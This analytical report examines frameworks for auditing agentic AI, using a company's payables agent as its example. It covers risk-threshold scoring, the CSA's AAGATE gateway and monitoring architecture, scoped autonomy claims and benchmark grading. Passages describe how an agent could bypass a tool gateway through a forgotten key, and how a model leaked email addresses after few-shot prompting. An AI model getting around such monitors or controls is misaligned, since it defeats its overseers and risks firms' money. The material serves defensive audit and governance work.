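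The weak point is how a team decides which risks to ignore. The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and keeps it only if both scores reach thresholds the organisation chose. In a worked example of a research assistant, the thresholds are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. If the manufacturer used those thresholds and scored an unauthorised transfer at 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood, it would drop the risk and the controls for it. A firm whose agent can move money should keep every risk with the highest impact score, however unlikely it seems.

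The same example shows how hard it is to keep such a register consistent. The main text lists ten relevant risks, including numbers 53 and 54, which the published register doesn't contain. The assessment in the appendix marks nine risks as relevant, only three of which are among the ten. An auditor would have to resolve this mismatch before checking anything, though Khoo and colleagues may just have renumbered the register between drafts. They acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

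A profile could avoid most of this trouble by leaving specific limits to each firm but requiring the firm to record, for each recommendation, its control, the threshold, the employee in charge, the evidence and what would count as failure. The Berkeley group would not have to guess the right payment limit for an unfamiliar manufacturer, and an auditor could reject a record with any of these fields left blank.

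### Software built to match a profile

The Cloud Security Alliance took a different approach to giving firms something they can check. Its draft profile maps the twelve extensions to AAGATE, a software architecture for governing agents.

| Part | Its job | With the payables agent | What an auditor could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | Passes or refuses an agent's calls to tools | Holds a payment above the supplier's limit | Whether it refuses a forbidden call |
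| Agent registry | Keeps a record of each agent | Separate entries for the main agent and its two sub-agents | Whether every login in use has an entry |
| Monitoring agent | Watches what other agents do | Flags 30 calls on one invoice instead of ten | Whether it notices a planted fault |
| Automatic stop | Cuts off an agent that breaches a limit | Blocks the agent's access to the bank | How many calls get through after the breach |

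The mapping shows a risk officer what sort of software could meet each extension, but a gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. If a forgotten key lets the invoice reader reach the bank directly, the gateway's log will show nothing wrong. Starting the audit sample from the bank's statement would expose a payment made this way, and comparing the registry with the logins in use would catch an unregistered agent.

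No outside group appears to have published a test of AAGATE. The Alliance publishes both the profile and the architecture, so the fit between them is not evidence that either works. The manufacturer should ask for an independent test that includes attempts to get around the gateway. The manufacturer should also check its existing controls, because its bank interface already does much of the gateway's job for the one tool that can lose money.

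### Claims that can fail

Hsu and colleagues start from the evidence. Their lead author is a former head of the OCC, the US bank supervisor, and several of them work with MLCommons, a nonprofit organisation. They use "profile" in a narrower sense than NIST does. Each of their profiles covers a single agent at a single firm and makes one claim, that the agent works reliably within a stated boundary:

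S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

S(D) is the scope of the claim about the deployed agent D. Each of its parts can turn out to be false: the autonomy tier T, the setting O the agent is meant for, the kinds of action A⁺ it may take, the kinds A⁻ it may not, and the controls C around it.

| Part | A claim about the payables agent | The claim fails if |
|---|---|---|
| T | It handles the whole task and asks the clerk when it is unsure | It settles doubtful matches alone |
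| O | It pays domestic invoices from approved suppliers | It carries on with a foreign invoice instead of handing it over |
| A⁺ and A⁻ | It may read, write to the ledger and pay, but not change permissions | Its login lets it change permissions, even if it never has |
| C | The bank interface enforces a limit for each supplier | The limits are in the manual but not in the software |

The draft's best idea is to make an agent's tier depend partly on how its human reviewers behave. Tier T2 is for agents that need a person's approval for every material action. A firm can claim T2 only if its logs show that reviewers take time over approvals and sometimes change or reject a proposal. If reviewers accept everything, the agent belongs at T3, regardless of its settings or the firm's written policy.

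The twelve classes of action are too coarse for the manufacturer. Writing to the ledger and editing the supplier file would probably both count as internal writes, but only the second lets an agent redirect payments. The manufacturer should permit one named kind of internal write, as Hsu and colleagues do in their example of a coding agent.

Evidence comes at three levels. At level 1, the firm compiles its own documents and settings but runs no tests. At level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment. At level 3, a qualified outsider runs the tests. The overall level is the lowest for any of the four parts, so an agent with independent tests of its setting, actions and controls still gets level 1 if only the firm's own documents and settings support its autonomy tier. A failure on a critical point blocks the profile, however good the average results are. The example profiles last a month,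 or until a material change to the model, tools or controls.

Hsu and colleagues are still asking for comments, and they list open questions that could make the idea unworkable. One is whether two reviewers would give the same agent the same tier. If they wouldn't, buyers could not compare profiles from different firms. The group plans to stop if even the first level proves too expensive or doesn't help anyone make a decision.

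A test also needs a rule for turning its result into a verdict. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) applies one such rule to published benchmark results for an old version of GPT-4. The test measured how often the model revealed an email address from earlier in its input. It never did so when asked directly, but did so 51 per cent of the time after one example of such a leak and 84 per cent after three. The method grades the worst result rather than the 45 per cent average, and assigns it an E.

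The manufacturer could copy this. It could send its test agent plain fraudulent emails, then forged ones from a real supplier's address, then a gradual series of thirty messages, and report the worst result rather than the average. It would have to choose its own grade boundaries, because Eticas sells audits and keeps most of its boundaries private. Outsiders therefore can't check why a system got a B instead of a C.

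### Gaps in the frameworks that auditors use

Auditors usually work from existing frameworks, so it matters whether these mention agents. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared the eight published categories of their taxonomy with 18 external frameworks. For the category on agentic AI, they found a close match in five frameworks, a weak match in two and no match in the other 11.

| Framework | Match for agentic risks |
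|---|---|
| CSA draft, OWASP's top ten risks for agents, AIUC-1 (a certification scheme for agents) | Close |
| IBM's AI Risk Atlas, AIR 2024 (a research catalogue) | Close |
| EU AI Act, NIST AI RMF | Weak |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile, ISO/IEC 42001 (a certifiable standard for managing AI) | None |

They conclude that an audit of an agent against the EU AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001 will be incomplete and needs a supplement written for agents. That is sound advice, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI rather than what a particular system does, so a firm could be certified without ever having tested its agent.

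The blank for NIST's Generative AI Profile understates the profile's coverage, which includes prompt injection and third-party plugins, both important risks for agents. Eticas classifies attacks under security, where it finds a close match with NIST's profile, and puts over-reliance on AI in a category it hasn't published yet. The result therefore depends partly on how Eticas divided its categories. Its own auditors also made the matches by hand, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that existing frameworks fall short.

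Eticas has run its full method, from test to grade, on examples from privacy and bias, but not on agentic risks.

### Who pays for the evidence

Proving compliance with a profile takes more work than adopting it. The traceability test covers about 100 items. At 15 minutes each, that is 25 hours a quarter for one recommendation. At the same rate, a hundred recommendations would take 2,500 hours a quarter, or about five full-time auditors. Some tests could share a sample and software could do much of the matching, but a firm of the manufacturer's size would still have to choose which recommendations to test. It should start with the controls between the agent and the bank, because a failure there can cost the firm money it may not get back.

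The profiles are voluntary, so nobody has to make that choice. PPC Land reports that the Berkeley group expects competitive pressure to lead some companies to skimp. Evaluation methods are still immature, so the first firms to test their agents seriously will also pay to develop methods that their rivals can later use for free.

Testing also creates a record of faults, which gives firms a reason to avoid it. A firm that discovers its agents share a key has to fix the problem or explain to its insurer why it didn't. A profile that only recommends testing does not change this incentive.

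Vendors face a similar problem. If buyers can't tell a well-tested agent from an untested one, a vendor that skipped the tests can charge less and win the sale. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that vendors and banks will both want flattering classifications, and they propose treating any claim without evidence as if the agent had no profile. That works only if someone rejects agents without profiles. A bank's supervisor could do so, but the manufacturer has no supervisor for its payables agent, so it has to press vendors itself as a buyer. It could ask each vendor what failed in its last round of tests and what it changed afterwards, and treat a report of no failures as a sign that the vendor probably didn't test very hard.
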